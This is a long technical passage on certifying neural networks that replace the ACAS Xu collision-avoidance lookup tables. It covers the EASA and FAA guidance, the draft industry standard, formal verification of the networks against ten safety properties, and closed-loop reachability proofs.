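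| LM-10, IMP-11 | Test the network against its requirements, first after training and again inside the constituent | Somebody has to define which departures from the table are acceptable |
| LM-12, IMP-09 | Show that ordinary input disturbances do not upset the output, over the whole domain | The table's own advisories change abruptly |
| LM-13, IMP-10 | Show that the network copes with adverse conditions, including edge cases and inputs outside the domain | The table has no entries outside its range |

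LM-10 and IMP-11 are the closest to ordinary software testing. The requirement might be a detection rate for a camera network, but for a network with a reference table it can be a list of allowed and forbidden substitutions, which a computer can check in every grid state. For instance, an applicant might allow a weak left in place of a strong left beyond a certain distance, but never a right turn. EASA also wants an analysis showing that the test cases cover every requirement.

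Training cannot make the network's advisory stable everywhere. In a symmetrical head-on encounter, a tiny change in the intruder's direction can change the best advisory from strong left to strong right. Both may be safe, and the table has to switch somewhere, so the table itself would fail a requirement that small disturbances never change the advisory. The applicant could instead apply the requirement to the scores, or require that the network switch no more often than the table under the same sensor noise. The second option is useful because the first small networks reversed their advisories more often than the table did.

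For robustness, EASA expects tests at the edges of the domain and outside it, as well as "adversarial" tests, which aim to find failures without being derived from a requirement. It suggests using optimisation programs to search for inputs that make the network fail and adding them to the training data. For ACAS Xu, such inputs would usually lie between grid points, so the applicant would first have to decide the correct scores for them. In 2024, EASA considered formal methods promising for robustness but limited to small neighbourhoods of individual inputs. The ACAS Xu networks are small enough that researchers have attempted proofs over much larger regions.

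Issue 02 also has a substitute for structural coverage. Under LM-16, the applicant confirms that the performance tests covered "all pairs of ODD parameters" (ODD stands for operational design domain). If this means pairs of values, the seven variables of the Xu grid have 9,914 such pairs, and 1,681 well-chosen tests could cover them all. This requirement is more demanding than code coverage, which one test can satisfy, but the tests would sample only a tiny fraction of the grid's 449 million states. They could easily miss an error that appears only at a particular distance, direction and heading. The full comparison with the table covers every combination of all seven variables, so the applicant's evidence on the grid would go well beyond what EASA asks for.

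At the end of this step, the applicant would hand over the comparison with the table, the off-grid test results, the stability and robustness analyses, and a complete description of the network for the programmers.

### Implementation and the second round of verification

The second half of the W begins with requirements for the airborne version's memory, processing time, number format and how closely its scores must match those of the trained network. The applicant then converts the network and writes the program that runs it, following DO-178C. EASA notes that graphics processors need new guidance because their timing is hard to analyse. The small ACAS Xu networks can run on an ordinary processor, which avoids that problem.

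The applicant must show that the conversion preserved the network's properties (IMP-06) and assess the differences between the training computer and the aircraft's computer (IMP-07). A tolerance on the scores alone would not be enough, because even a rounding difference can change the advisory.

IMP-07 no longer applies if the applicant verifies all the network's properties on the aircraft computer itself, which looks feasible for these networks. The small networks take about a fiftieth of the large network's 0.6 milliseconds per evaluation, so they would evaluate all 449 million states in about an hour and a half on a modern computer. An avionics computer 100 times slower would take a little over six days.

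IMP-11 requires testing the constituent both on its target computer and when connected to the rest of its subsystem, including the sensors that feed it directly. The second setting adds the weighted candidate states, the online scores and multiple intruders. A state-by-state comparison of advisories would not have revealed the wide gaps between scores that upset the online adjustments in the early small networks.

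The applicant would hand over the converted network, the usual DO-178C records for the program, and the results of both sets of tests. Finally, EASA asks for a check that the verification was complete, and for the data sets and tools to stay under configuration control so that the applicant can reproduce the network later.

### What MLEAP did with ACAS Xu

EASA left several means of compliance open and commissioned a two-year research project, MLEAP, to find some of them. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) covers three test cases: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and ACAS Xu. The targets for the first two were a word error rate of 10% and a detection accuracy of 95%. The target for ACAS Xu was a model that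 can "completely fit" the lookup tables, and the consortium compared several models built for that purpose.

The targets differ because replacing a lookup table is an unusual case. The table has a right answer for every entry, whereas nobody expects perfect transcription of a noisy radio call. None of the published ACAS Xu networks described so far meets the target for replacing a table.

The project also used ACAS Xu as its main example of simple numerical data in its tests of completeness and representativeness. The researchers identified more than fifteen factors that affect these two properties and tried both methods from the research literature and commercial tools, but no method isolated even a few of the factors. The results were "fuzzy" and needed expert interpretation, though the consortium still found the methods useful for organising an assessment.

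That result is discouraging for applicants with images or speech, who have no better option. It matters less for ACAS Xu, where the grid's contents are known exactly. EASA recommends one of the project's methods, which reduces the data to a two- or three-dimensional plot and looks for clusters and empty areas. A regular grid would probably fill such a plot fairly evenly, even though it contains no data between its points.

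The consortium reviewed the available generalisation bounds and warned that networks that score better on some measures based on the size of their weights tend to do worse on new data. EASA had hoped that MLEAP would help refine LM-04 and LM-14. For a network that replaces a lookup table, bounds based on large simulated test sets still look more useful than those based on the network's complexity.

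### European rules in preparation

EASA is now turning the concept paper into regulation. Its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on Issue 02 and divide it into four parts: a general framework, the accompanying guidance, and two rounds of changes to the rules for particular areas of aviation. The rules to be amended include those for initial airworthiness and for uncrewed aircraft, which an ACAS Xu manufacturer would need.

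| Document | Status in late 2026 | Relevance to an ACAS Xu network |
|---|---|---|
| Concept paper, Issue 02 | Published March 2024 | Objectives for AI Levels 1 and 2, with no Level A or B software |
| NPA 2025-07 | Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had yet to publish its responses in September | General requirements for AI Levels 1 and 2 |
| Second proposal | Still planned in September 2026 | Would apply the general requirements to specific areas |
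| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Comments closed on 12 August 2026 | Adds AI Level 3 and further techniques |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft, with publication planned for 31 December 2026 | Supervised offline learning up to Level C in the August 2025 draft |

EASA published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 in response to the European Union's AI Act, whose requirements for high-risk systems have to enter aviation law through EASA's own rules. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* says the proposal covers AI-based assistance and human-AI teaming, the same two AI levels as in Issue 02, and that the second proposal would follow in 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that, as of September, EASA had not yet responded to the comments on the first proposal or published the second. An applicant today would therefore still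 negotiate project by project.

Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper followed on 3 June 2026. EASA (2026) announced that it extends the framework to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 applications, in which the human may be remote or absent. Level 3 could matter for ACAS Xu, since an uncrewed aircraft that lost its control link might have to avoid traffic without anybody able to override it. In September, EASA (2026) also told aviation authorities about a new Level 0 for systems that process information but neither interact directly with a user nor influence a decision, which would exclude a collision avoidance network. LM-04, IMP-11 and the other labels come from Issue 02, so an applicant working from a later issue has to match objectives by content rather than number.

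*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of the new draft, describes an idea that could affect the level limit. EASA could lower an AI system's required assurance level by one step if the system demonstrably makes operations safer overall. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures, could not take the level below a set floor, and would need approval from a dedicated EASA board. Issue 02, by contrast, rules out any reduction for items within an AI/ML constituent.

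If EASA adopted the idea and accepted it for hazardous failures, a Level B function might become Level C. The outcome would depend on what the networks are compared with. The small networks showed no clear safety benefit over the full table, but the benefit could be large compared with an aircraft that has no collision avoidance at all. A manufacturer might argue that the second comparison is the fair one for a computer that cannot hold the table. That argument would weaken if some other method could fit the table into the same computer.

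### The FAA's approach

The FAA has no equivalent set of objectives. In a 2025 comparison of the two authorities, Bezzecchi and colleagues describe EASA as starting by writing standards and the FAA as starting by learning from applications. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* keeps existing procedures wherever they work and resolves the remaining questions through issue papers. It separates "learned" systems, whose weights are fixed, from "learning" systems, which continue to change, and begins with learned systems, which clearly include a network that copies a table.

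The roadmap also recommends starting with functions of low criticality, such as Level D advice to pilots, and gaining experience on lower-risk aircraft, including uncrewed ones. The recommendation about aircraft favours ACAS Xu, but the one about criticality does not. The Collins network that recommends cruising altitudes followed this approach, and the FAA approved the resulting method for use with several technical standard orders. A manufacturer could propose an ACAS Xu network in the same way, but the Collins approval is little evidence of how the FAA would respond to a more critical function.

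The FAA's roadmap relies on industry standards for the longer term, so the draft from SAE and EUROCAE matters in the United States as well as in Europe.

### The draft standard and its limits

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting in August 2025, describes the seventh draft of the industry standard. The draft's central concept is the machine learning constituent, which is one or more models and the data processing they need, treated as a single unit for assurance. The constituent can contain several pieces of software and hardware, or be one part of a single piece of software. Existing standards still apply to the system that contains it and to the conventional software around it.

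If the ACAS Xu constituent contained all the small networks and the code that chooses between them, the applicant could state requirements for the combined scores and test them as a whole. If each network were its own constituent, that code would fall outside, and the applicant would have to address mistakes in it through conventional software assurance.

The first issue of the standard would cover only models trained by supervised learning before delivery and unchanged in service. A network trained on the ACAS X table meets both conditions, since the table supplies the correct output for every input. The first issue would also exclude any airborne constituent above Level C. The applicant must still carry out the usual hazard assessment, and cannot use the standard if that assessment calls for Level A or B. Information security and human factors are also outside its scope.

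The two bodies say the level limit guards against "novelty uncertainties". EASA gives more specific reasons. It has little operational experience with its guidance, and nobody has yet worked out a means of compliance for some difficult objectives at the highest levels. The two limits are the same for aircraft, but for air traffic control on the ground, the draft standard would allow software one step more critical than EASA would accept.

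The standard is behind schedule. The first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE opened its own consultation that August. SAE planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication for June. Late in 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. Reports on worked examples and on reinforcement learning are due in June 2027. The separate report on reinforcement learning suggests that the first issue still covers only supervised learning. The page gives no maximum software level, so it is uncertain whether the Level C limit remained after the later rounds of comments.

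### What the Level C limit means for collision avoidance

The FAA classifies a missing or incorrect resolution advisory as hazardous for ACAS Xa. If authorities also classify a wrong turn by an uncrewed aircraft as hazardous, a network that chooses ACAS Xu's advisories would need Level B assurance. Under Issue 02, EASA would not initially accept the network, and the manufacturer could not use ED-324/ARP6983 to show compliance.

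Giving the network a smaller role would avoid the limit but lose most of the network's value. For example, it could supply information that a remote pilot was free to ignore while a conventional system issued the actual advisories, but that system would still need the table in memory.

An applicant could also surround the network with conventional Level B software that catches its mistakes, and argue that the network itself can then be Level C. Ordinary system design sometimes permits this allocation, but EASA bans such reductions within an AI/ML constituent, which prevents it at least where the network and its checker share a constituent. The applicant could draw the constituent's boundary to exclude the checker, but EASA might regard that as the same reduction. This question applies directly to the safety net of stored table entries.

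An applicant might also avoid the machine learning rules entirely by calling the network a compressed data file. DO-178C's category for parameter data gives that argument some support, but EASA's definitions make it difficult. They depend on whether a model came from a data-driven learning process, and this network did. EASA also used ACAS Xu as a test case for its machine learning guidance.

The best objection to the limit is that it depends only on the consequences of failure, not on how much the applicant can prove. Most of the reasons for caution about machine learning concern unknown inputs and incomplete data. An ACAS Xu network with rounded inputs has neither problem, because its developers can run every possible input on the aircraft's own computer and list every error. The draft standard would still exclude this network, while accepting a Level C network that reads camera images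 and has much weaker evidence behind it.

There are good reasons not to make an exception on those grounds alone. A complete list of errors does not make them harmless, and unless states are rounded to the grid, the list omits those between grid points. The standard would also have to define how complete a reference must be to qualify, and applicants with a high-quality simulator instead of a table would ask for the same treatment. With so few learned components in service, a simple limit is easier to enforce.

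Excluding networks from Level B does little harm if manufacturers can fit the exact table into existing computers by another method. Otherwise, some uncrewed aircraft may fly with less capable collision avoidance, or with none, because the authorities would not accept a network whose errors were all known.

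## Proving properties of the network by formal verification

Comparing the network with the reference table does not check encounters between grid points, but a formal proof can cover them. Such a proof establishes an open-loop property, which is a statement about the network's output at a single instant, such as "the network never returns clear of conflict when a fast intruder is close and straight ahead".

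A solver proves a property by showing that no input within specified limits violates it. The solver combines those limits, the network's arithmetic and the negation of the desired result, then searches for values that satisfy all three. Any values it finds are a counterexample, which an engineer can run through the network.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Hidden units that replace negative values with zero are called rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A network with two of them might compute

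$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5),\qquad 0\le x\le 1$$

Suppose that y must never reach 0.6. The simplest check uses intervals. The first unit's output lies between 0 and 1 and the second's between 0 and 0.5, so y lies between 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 1 − 0 = 1. This range is correct but too wide to prove the property. Its upper end requires x = 1 in the first unit and x ≤ 0.5 in the second, which is impossible because both units receive the same x.

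Splitting the region at x = 0.5, where the second unit switches on, solves the problem:

| Range of x | First unit | Second unit | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | x | 0 | x, so between 0 and 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | x | x − 0.5 | Exactly 0.5 |

The true range is [0, 0.5], and the property holds. Within each half, each unit stays either on or off, so the network reduces to a linear formula. The solver has to keep that formula, because intervals alone would still give [0, 1] for the second half.

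### How Reluplex searches

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) presented Reluplex, a solver they tested on the 45 public ACAS Xu networks. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear equations and inequalities. Simplex cannot directly handle ReLUs, which set negative values to zero, so Reluplex gives each ReLU one variable for its input and another for its output. The two variables may temporarily hold values that do not satisfy the ReLU.

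In the small example, the first unit is always on, so y = x − r, where r is the output of the second unit. Reluplex searches for a solution with y ≥ 0.6 and might start with x = 0.6 and r = 0. The second unit's input is then 0.1, so r should also be 0.1. Correcting r lowers y to 0.5. Raising x to 0.7 brings y back to 0.6, but r is wrong again. After five corrections to the same unit, Reluplex checks separately the cases where the unit is off and on. Since y is at most 0.5 when the unit is off and exactly 0.5 when it is on, y cannot reach 0.6, which proves the property.

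Delaying the split saves a lot of work. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest. They also gave Reluplex and five general-purpose solvers eight simple queries with a four-hour limit. Reluplex answered all eight, each within 93 seconds, while the best general-purpose solver answered three.

### Enclosing all possible outputs

Abstract interpretation starts with a shape that contains the whole input region and calculates, layer by layer, another shape large enough to contain every value that can occur. Intervals are the simplest such shape. If the final shape contains no forbidden output, the property holds. Otherwise the property may still hold, because the shape can include outputs the network never produces, so the tool splits the input region and tries again. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*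 (2026) describes a more precise shape that, with repeated splitting, proved three of the ACAS Xu properties on every network to which they apply.

Star sets describe a shape by a centre, a set of directions and linear limits on how far points may lie along them. They can therefore record that two units depend on the same input. An exact analysis splits the star in two whenever a unit could be either on or off. A faster, approximate analysis keeps one star and encloses the unit's bent graph in a triangle. For the second unit in the example, the triangle is

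$$r\ge 0,\qquad r\ge x-0.5,\qquad r\le x/2$$

Since y = x − r, these limits give the true range, 0 ≤ y ≤ 0.5, without any split. In a larger network, the extra space inside each triangle adds up. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) reports both difficulties for one ACAS Xu property. The exact analysis exceeded its 48-hour limit on three networks, and the approximate analysis could verify only some of them.

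### Why the cost grows

Every unit that can be both on and off within the region may double the number of cases, so the worst case for 300 units is 2³⁰⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete by turning logic puzzles into networks. For three values that are each 0 or 1, the expression

$$1-\max(0,\;1-q_1-q_2-q_3)$$

is 1 if at least one of them is 1, and otherwise 0. By combining many such expressions, they built networks that can produce a chosen output only if the whole puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also be fast on every such puzzle, and nobody knows of a method that is.

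The time a proof takes depends heavily on the size of the input region, because more of the network's units can switch on or off in a larger one. Katz and colleagues tested whether small changes to the network's inputs could change its advisory. For one encounter, the proof took 6 seconds when each input could change by up to 0.01, and about four hours when the limit was 0.1.

### The ten properties

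Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the ACAS Xu networks, which give the best advisory the lowest score. Properties 5 to 10 each apply to a single network, listed in the table by its previous advisory and τ.

| | Property | Networks | Reluplex result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for clear of conflict is at most 1,500 | All 45 | Holds on 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
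| 2 | In the same encounters, clear of conflict never has the worst score | 36, all with a turn as the previous advisory | Holds on 1, fails on 35 | 23 hours |
| 3 | If the intruder is close ahead and approaching, never clear of conflict | 42 | Holds on all | 8 hours |
| 4 | If the intruder is close ahead and flying away more slowly than own aircraft, never clear of conflict | 42 | Holds on all | 3.5 hours |
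| 5 | If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, strong right | Clear of conflict, 0 s | Holds | 5.4 hours |
| 6 | If the intruder is far enough away, clear of conflict | Clear of conflict, 0 s | Holds | 50 hours |
| 7 | If τ is large, never a strong turn | Clear of conflict, 100 s | Timed out | – |
| 8 | If τ is large, either clear of conflict or weak left | Weak left, 100 s | Fails | 11 hours |
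| 9 | If the intruder is near, strong left | Weak right, 5 s | Holds | 28 hours |
| 10 | If the intruder is far away, clear of conflict | Strong left, 20 s | Holds | 5.5 hours |

Properties 3 and 4 leave out the three networks with clear of conflict as the previous advisory and τ of 60 seconds or more.

Two of the properties failed. Katz and colleagues accepted the failures of property 2 because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so "clear of conflict" can score badly after a turn advisory even when the intruder is far away. They treated the counterexample to property 8 as an error because the network's advisory differed from the table's, and they planned to retrain the network.

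### What current verifiers achieve

The same properties are now a standard test in an annual competition for verification tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 186 cases, which cover properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. With a limit of 116 seconds per case, three tools solved every case and found that the property held in 139 and failed in 47. One of the three, PyRAT, proved property 1 in one to three seconds per network, whereas Reluplex had averaged 2.7 hours. Part of the gain comes from newer hardware, including graphics processors.

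The results also settle the cases that Reluplex left open. The published list appears to go through the properties and networks in order. If so, property 1 holds on all 45 networks, and properties 3 and 4 fail only on the three networks that Katz and colleagues had left out. The other two failures are among properties 5 to 10. One is property 8, and the other must be property 7, because Reluplex had proved properties 5, 6, 9 and 10. The network for property 7 therefore advises a strong turn in some encounters where vertical separation will last another 100 seconds.

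### The same properties on the reference tables

Boniol and colleagues checked the properties on the current Xu tables, which they had converted into decision diagrams that return exactly the same advisories. Properties 3, 4, 6, 9 and 10 hold on all five tables, one for each previous advisory. The other five compare with the networks as follows:

| Property | On the networks | Tables where it holds | Tables where it fails |
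|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Holds on all 45 | Weak left, weak right | Clear of conflict, strong left, strong right |
| 2 | Fails on most | Weak left, weak right | Clear of conflict, strong left, strong right |
| 5 | Holds for clear of conflict | Clear of conflict, weak left, strong left | Weak right, strong right |
| 7 | Fails for clear of conflict | Clear of conflict, strong left, strong right | Weak left, weak right |
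| 8 | Fails for weak left | Weak left | None (applies only to weak left) |

Boniol and colleagues overstate the conflict between the tables and the networks when they conclude that the tables violate several properties previously shown to hold on the networks. Of the four properties that fail on some table, Reluplex had proved only properties 1 and 5. Property 2 had already failed on 35 networks, and Reluplex had timed out on property 7. Properties 5 and 7 fail only on tables for previous advisories that their original versions did not cover. For the previous advisory that Katz and colleagues specified, the table satisfies both properties, but the network violates property 7.

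The remaining conflict, over property 1, probably arose because the two checks tested different statements. Properties 1 and 2 concern scores, but the diagrams store only the best advisory, so they cannot show whether another advisory scores above 1,500 or ranks last. Boniol and colleagues do not explain how they restated these properties. They probably restated both as "the advisory is clear of conflict", because the two properties have the same input conditions and gave identical results on all five tables.

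That would be a much stricter requirement. A table that ranked clear of conflict second of five would satisfy the original property 2 but fail the new version. It also isn't obvious that the table should always give clear of conflict in these encounters. The intruder is at least 55,948 feet away, but own aircraft is flying at 1,145 feet per second or more and would cover that distance in 49 seconds. If the intruder is straight ahead, a turn may be reasonable.

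A fair comparison would check the original properties against the scores in the full tables, after confirming that a limit of 1,500 means the same thing on both scales. It would also need networks trained on the current tables.

### Is the table or the property the specification?

Boniol and colleagues ask whether the ground truth is the table or the properties that express what operators expect. An applicant can't simply require a network meant to replace the table to satisfy both, because if the table violates a property in some state, the network must either depart from the table or violate the property there.

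Where a property and the table disagree at a grid point, the table should take precedence. The simulations behind ACAS X tested the logic as a whole, whereas researchers wrote the ten properties to check a set of prototype networks. Katz and colleagues also used the table to decide that the failure of property 8 was a real error. An applicant should therefore check every proposed property against the table before using it to judge a network. This check takes little computation because a computer only has to read the stored states.

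A property that the table violates can still reveal a real problem, such as the dangerous advisories that Jeannin and colleagues found. Collision-avoidance specialists then have to decide whether the property is too strict or the table is wrong. If they depart from the table, the new behaviour becomes a derived requirement.

Properties can also specify what the network should do between grid points, which is the best reason to prove them even when a complete reference table exists.

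### When the proof and the aircraft use different arithmetic

Most verifiers model networks in exact real arithmetic, but computers round after almost every operation. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that this difference can invalidate a proof. They worked with image classifiers and a verifier that was supposed to give an exact answer. They dimmed an image until the verifier could only just prove that small changes would not alter its classification. Then they took the permitted change that came closest to altering the classification and added tiny random adjustments until rounding errors made the network misclassify the image, which the verifier had ruled out. Different programs for running the same network rounded differently, so each needed its own search.

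This matters in collision avoidance even without an attacker, because the best two scores are often close together. Reluplex itself uses rounded arithmetic, since exact arithmetic would be at least ten times slower. It measures the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilds its equations if the error exceeds one millionth, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

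The ACAS Xu results may include a false counterexample caused by rounding. Reluplex reported that property 2 failed on 35 of its 36 networks and held on one. In the 2026 competition, the property appears to have failed on 34 of the same networks and held on two. A false counterexample from Reluplex would explain the difference, and Jia and Rinard (2021) mention in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* that other researchers had seen Reluplex produce them.

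The competition now runs every counterexample through the same reference software. If the output breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the result can't overturn another tool's proof. This is fair to competitors, but an aircraft has no such tolerance when it picks the best score. An applicant could prove each property with a margin, for example that clear of conflict always scores worse than some turn by more than the largest possible rounding error. That requires a proven limit on the rounding error for the aircraft's own processor and compiled code.

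### How little the ten properties cover

Property 7 covers the full range of inputs to its network: distances up to 60,760 feet, all directions and headings, own speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second, and intruder speeds up to 1,200. Most of the others cover a tiny part of that space. For property 3, the shares of the five ranges are

$$\frac{300}{60{,}760}\times\frac{0.12}{2\pi}\times\frac{0.0416}{2\pi}\times\frac{220}{1{,}100}\times\frac{240}{1{,}200}\approx 2.5\times10^{-8}$$

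or about one part in 40 million. Property 4 fixes the intruder's relative heading at exactly zero, so it has no volume at all. Property 1 covers about 0.02% of the space but limits only a score, not the choice of advisory.

Forty of the 45 networks have no properties beyond the first four, and for these the proofs restrict the choice of advisory in at most one part in 40 million of the input space. Volume is a poor measure of importance, since close head-on encounters matter far more than most others. But a network could satisfy all its properties and still advise turning towards the intruder in most encounters that call for a turn.

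An applicant could derive broader properties from the table. For instance, within each grid cell, the network might be allowed to choose only advisories that the table gives at one of the cell's 32 corners. At the resolution of the current tables, one network would cover about 7 million cells. Checking them at one second each would take 81 days on one machine, although many machines could share the work. The check would fail in any cell where the network chose an advisory found at none of the corners, which would at least show where the errors are.

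Most network verifiers have worked with a separate range for each input, so they could not check properties that relate one input to another. Boniol and colleagues added an eleventh property that relates two inputs: if an intruder behind own aircraft is flying no faster than own aircraft, the advisory is clear of conflict. This property holds on all five tables. The competition's file format introduced in 2026 allows such linear relations for networks too.

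### Rounding the inputs and checking every case

Jia and Rinard (2021) avoid both the arithmetic problem and the gaps between properties. Like Christensen and colleagues, they round each input to a fixed grid before it reaches the network, so a computer can run the network on every possible input. If these runs use the aircraft's own processor and code, the results include every rounding error that will occur in service.

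The researchers could not obtain the original training data for regulatory reasons, so they extended the public HCAS system to four speeds for each aircraft. For one value of τ and one previous advisory, the extended system had 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 states. They trained two networks, which matched the table's advisory in 96.87% and 98.54% of the states. They then compared enumeration with ReluVal, an interval-based verifier.

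| | Small network (5 layers of 50 units) | Large network (7 layers of 100 units) |
|---|---|---|
| ReluVal, property 9 | 0.622 s | 171.239 s |
| Enumeration, states within property 9 | 0.002 s | 0.002 s |
| Enumeration, all states | 0.384 s | 0.866 s |

The time needed to check all the states grows only in proportion to the time needed to run the network, regardless of how many units can switch. The same check also covers every other property. Jia and Rinard report a speed-up of tens of thousands of times for the large network and a single property. For the small network, checking all the states was less than twice as fast as ReluVal.

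Rounding changes which states a property covers. Property 9 includes intruder directions down to −0.4 radians, but on this grid −0.4 rounds to −0.471, which is outside the property's range. The check must still include −0.471, because some encounters the property covers will round to it. Jia and Rinard's definition requires this, but their count of 60 states appears to omit it. Their run over all the states does not depend on that count.

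Formal verification suits ACAS Xu because each network has only five inputs. An applicant could use a finer grid, but the network would still interpolate between table entries, and halving the interval for all five inputs would multiply the number of states by about 32.

Once the applicant has the full list of outputs, they can check a property by searching that list. The proof applies only to the network with its rounding step, so the aircraft must use the same step. The proof also covers only a single instant, and a series of individually acceptable advisories can still bring two aircraft too close together.

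### What credit DO-333 could give

Under DO-333, an applicant can use proofs to show that a design complies with its high-level requirements. If the weights count as low-level requirements, a proof that the network never advises "clear of conflict" in certain encounters would be evidence that it meets that requirement, but would not supply the missing traceability.

Where proof replaces testing, the applicant needs an alternative to structural coverage. DO-333 requires evidence that the analysis covers each requirement completely and that the set of requirements is itself complete. The ten properties would fall far short of a complete set. A requirement based on the whole table, with rounded inputs and a defined treatment for every disagreement, could be complete. Some tests on the aircraft's computer would still be necessary.

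The verifier would normally need to be qualified as a tool, because an error could go undetected if the verifier wrongly reported that a property holds. In the 2026 competition, three tools received penalties for wrong or unsupported answers on the ACAS Xu cases, though most of the penalties went to an early prototype. Even the overall winner received a penalty on another benchmark. The leading verifiers are also large programs that change from year to year.

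The applicant could reduce the burden by having the verifier write out its proof so that a much smaller program can check each step. The applicant could then qualify this proof checker instead of the verifier. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. For a network with rounded inputs, the short program that checks every state would be easier to qualify than either the verifier or the proof checker.

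## Checking the network through whole encounters

An encounter can last more than a minute, and each advisory changes the situation in which the network gives the next one. A network can therefore satisfy every open-loop property and still lead two aircraft into a near mid-air collision. A closed-loop property covers the whole encounter. The most important one here is that no encounter beginning outside the system's range ends in a near mid-air collision.

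Researchers have proved this for simplified systems under narrow assumptions. Bak and Tran ran a similar test on the public ACAS Xu networks, which failed it. They do not report running the reference table in the same encounters, so it remains unclear whether the fault lies in the networks or in the policy they learned.

### Following many encounters at once

A simulation follows one encounter at a time. Reachability analysis follows a whole range of encounters by calculating every state that the two aircraft could reach:

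1. Divide the possible states into small cells, and mark every cell in which an encounter could begin.
2. For each marked cell, use a network verifier to find every advisory that the network gives anywhere inside it.
3. For each of those advisories, calculate the range of states one second later.
4. Mark every cell that this range touches, and repeat until the marked cells include a near mid-air collision or stop changing.

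If the method never marks a collision cell, the system is safe under the assumed motion. A marked collision cell may be a false alarm, because the method treats an advisory that is possible somewhere in a cell as possible everywhere in it.

In VCAS, with an intruder in level flight, one second of motion is

$$h'=h-v-\tfrac12 a,\qquad v'=v+a$$

where h is the intruder's height above own aircraft in feet, v is own vertical speed in feet per second, and a is own acceleration. In an invented example, the network gives "descend" in part of a cell and "climb" in the rest, and the pilot accelerates at 12.2 feet per second squared either way.

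| | Intruder's height above own aircraft (ft) | Own vertical speed (ft/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 to 120 | 0 to 2 |
| After descending for 1 second | 104.1 to 126.1 | −12.2 to −10.2 |
| After descending for 2 seconds | 120.4 to 144.4 | −24.4 to −22.4 |
| After climbing for 1 second | 91.9 to 113.9 | 12.2 to 14.2 |
| After climbing, then descending | 83.8 to 107.8 | 0 to 2 |

Either advisory might be reasonable by itself, since own aircraft could pass above or below the intruder. But a climb followed by a descent leaves own aircraft with its original vertical speed and at least 12 feet closer to the intruder's height. If the network kept alternating between the two, own aircraft would drift into the intruder's path.

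### What Julian and Kochenderfer guaranteed

Julian and Kochenderfer applied this method to networks trained on VCAS and HCAS. For VCAS, they used 653,600 cells and assumed that the intruder flew level and that the pilot responded at once with a fixed acceleration. Under those assumptions, the aircraft are at least 390 feet apart vertically when they lose horizontal separation. The marked cells stop changing 29 seconds later, so the guarantee has no time limit.

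The researchers then let the acceleration vary. The proof still worked when it varied by up to 5 feet per second squared either way, but failed at 6. At 5, the smallest separation fell to 101 feet, just above the 100-foot limit. This range covers all the responses to climb and descend advisories that the designers assumed when calculating the VCAS table, but not all the manoeuvres they allowed after "clear of conflict".

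The guarantee did not hold with a three-second pilot delay. If the intruder is slightly above, the network advises the pilot to descend. A pilot still following an earlier advisory may climb past the intruder. The network then reverses its advice, and the cycle can repeat. Adding a rule that blocks a second reversal restored the guarantee.

The HCAS proof took 227 processor-hours and covered 74.1 million cells. It assumed that own aircraft flew at 200 feet per second, that the intruder flew straight at 185, and that strong turns were at exactly 3.5 degrees per second rather than the nominal 3. The guaranteed separation was 1,046 feet. The analysis checks positions only once a second, but this leaves an ample margin because the distance can dip by at most 193 feet between checks at these speeds.

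This guarantee failed when the turn rates varied even slightly, because a collision cell became reachable. Julian and Kochenderfer reduced the penalty for alerts in the table and retrained the networks. The proof then held with a variation of 0.2 degrees per second, but the new networks produced more alerts. They could not prove safety when both aircraft flew at the same speed, or when position errors could reach 5% of the distance. With those errors, many cells allowed both a strong left and a strong right advisory, so the analysis could not exclude endless reversals.

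*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) also analysed VCAS networks with level-flying intruders and found unsafe advisories. In one example, the network reverses a climb of at least 1,500 feet per minute into a descent of at least 1,500. This need not conflict with Julian and Kochenderfer's result, because they considered only states that an encounter could reach under their assumptions, whereas the later study sought safety from every state in which safety was still achievable.

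### Proofs for the full-size networks

The public ACAS Xu networks are larger than those for HCAS and accept a range of speeds. In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) analysed the five networks for aircraft at the same altitude. They fixed the speeds at 700 feet per second for the system's own aircraft and 600 for the intruder, which first appeared 8,000 feet away and flew straight. Their method computes bounds that contain the aircraft's motion throughout each second, so it cannot miss a collision that occurs between advisories.

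After 12 days of computation, Clavière and colleagues had proved safety for 90.3% of the starting states. The figure was only about 75% for intruders approaching from the front left or front right. The remaining states may also be safe, since the method overestimates where the aircraft can go. The researchers suggest a monitor that would switch to a more robust controller whenever an encounter began in one of these unproven states.

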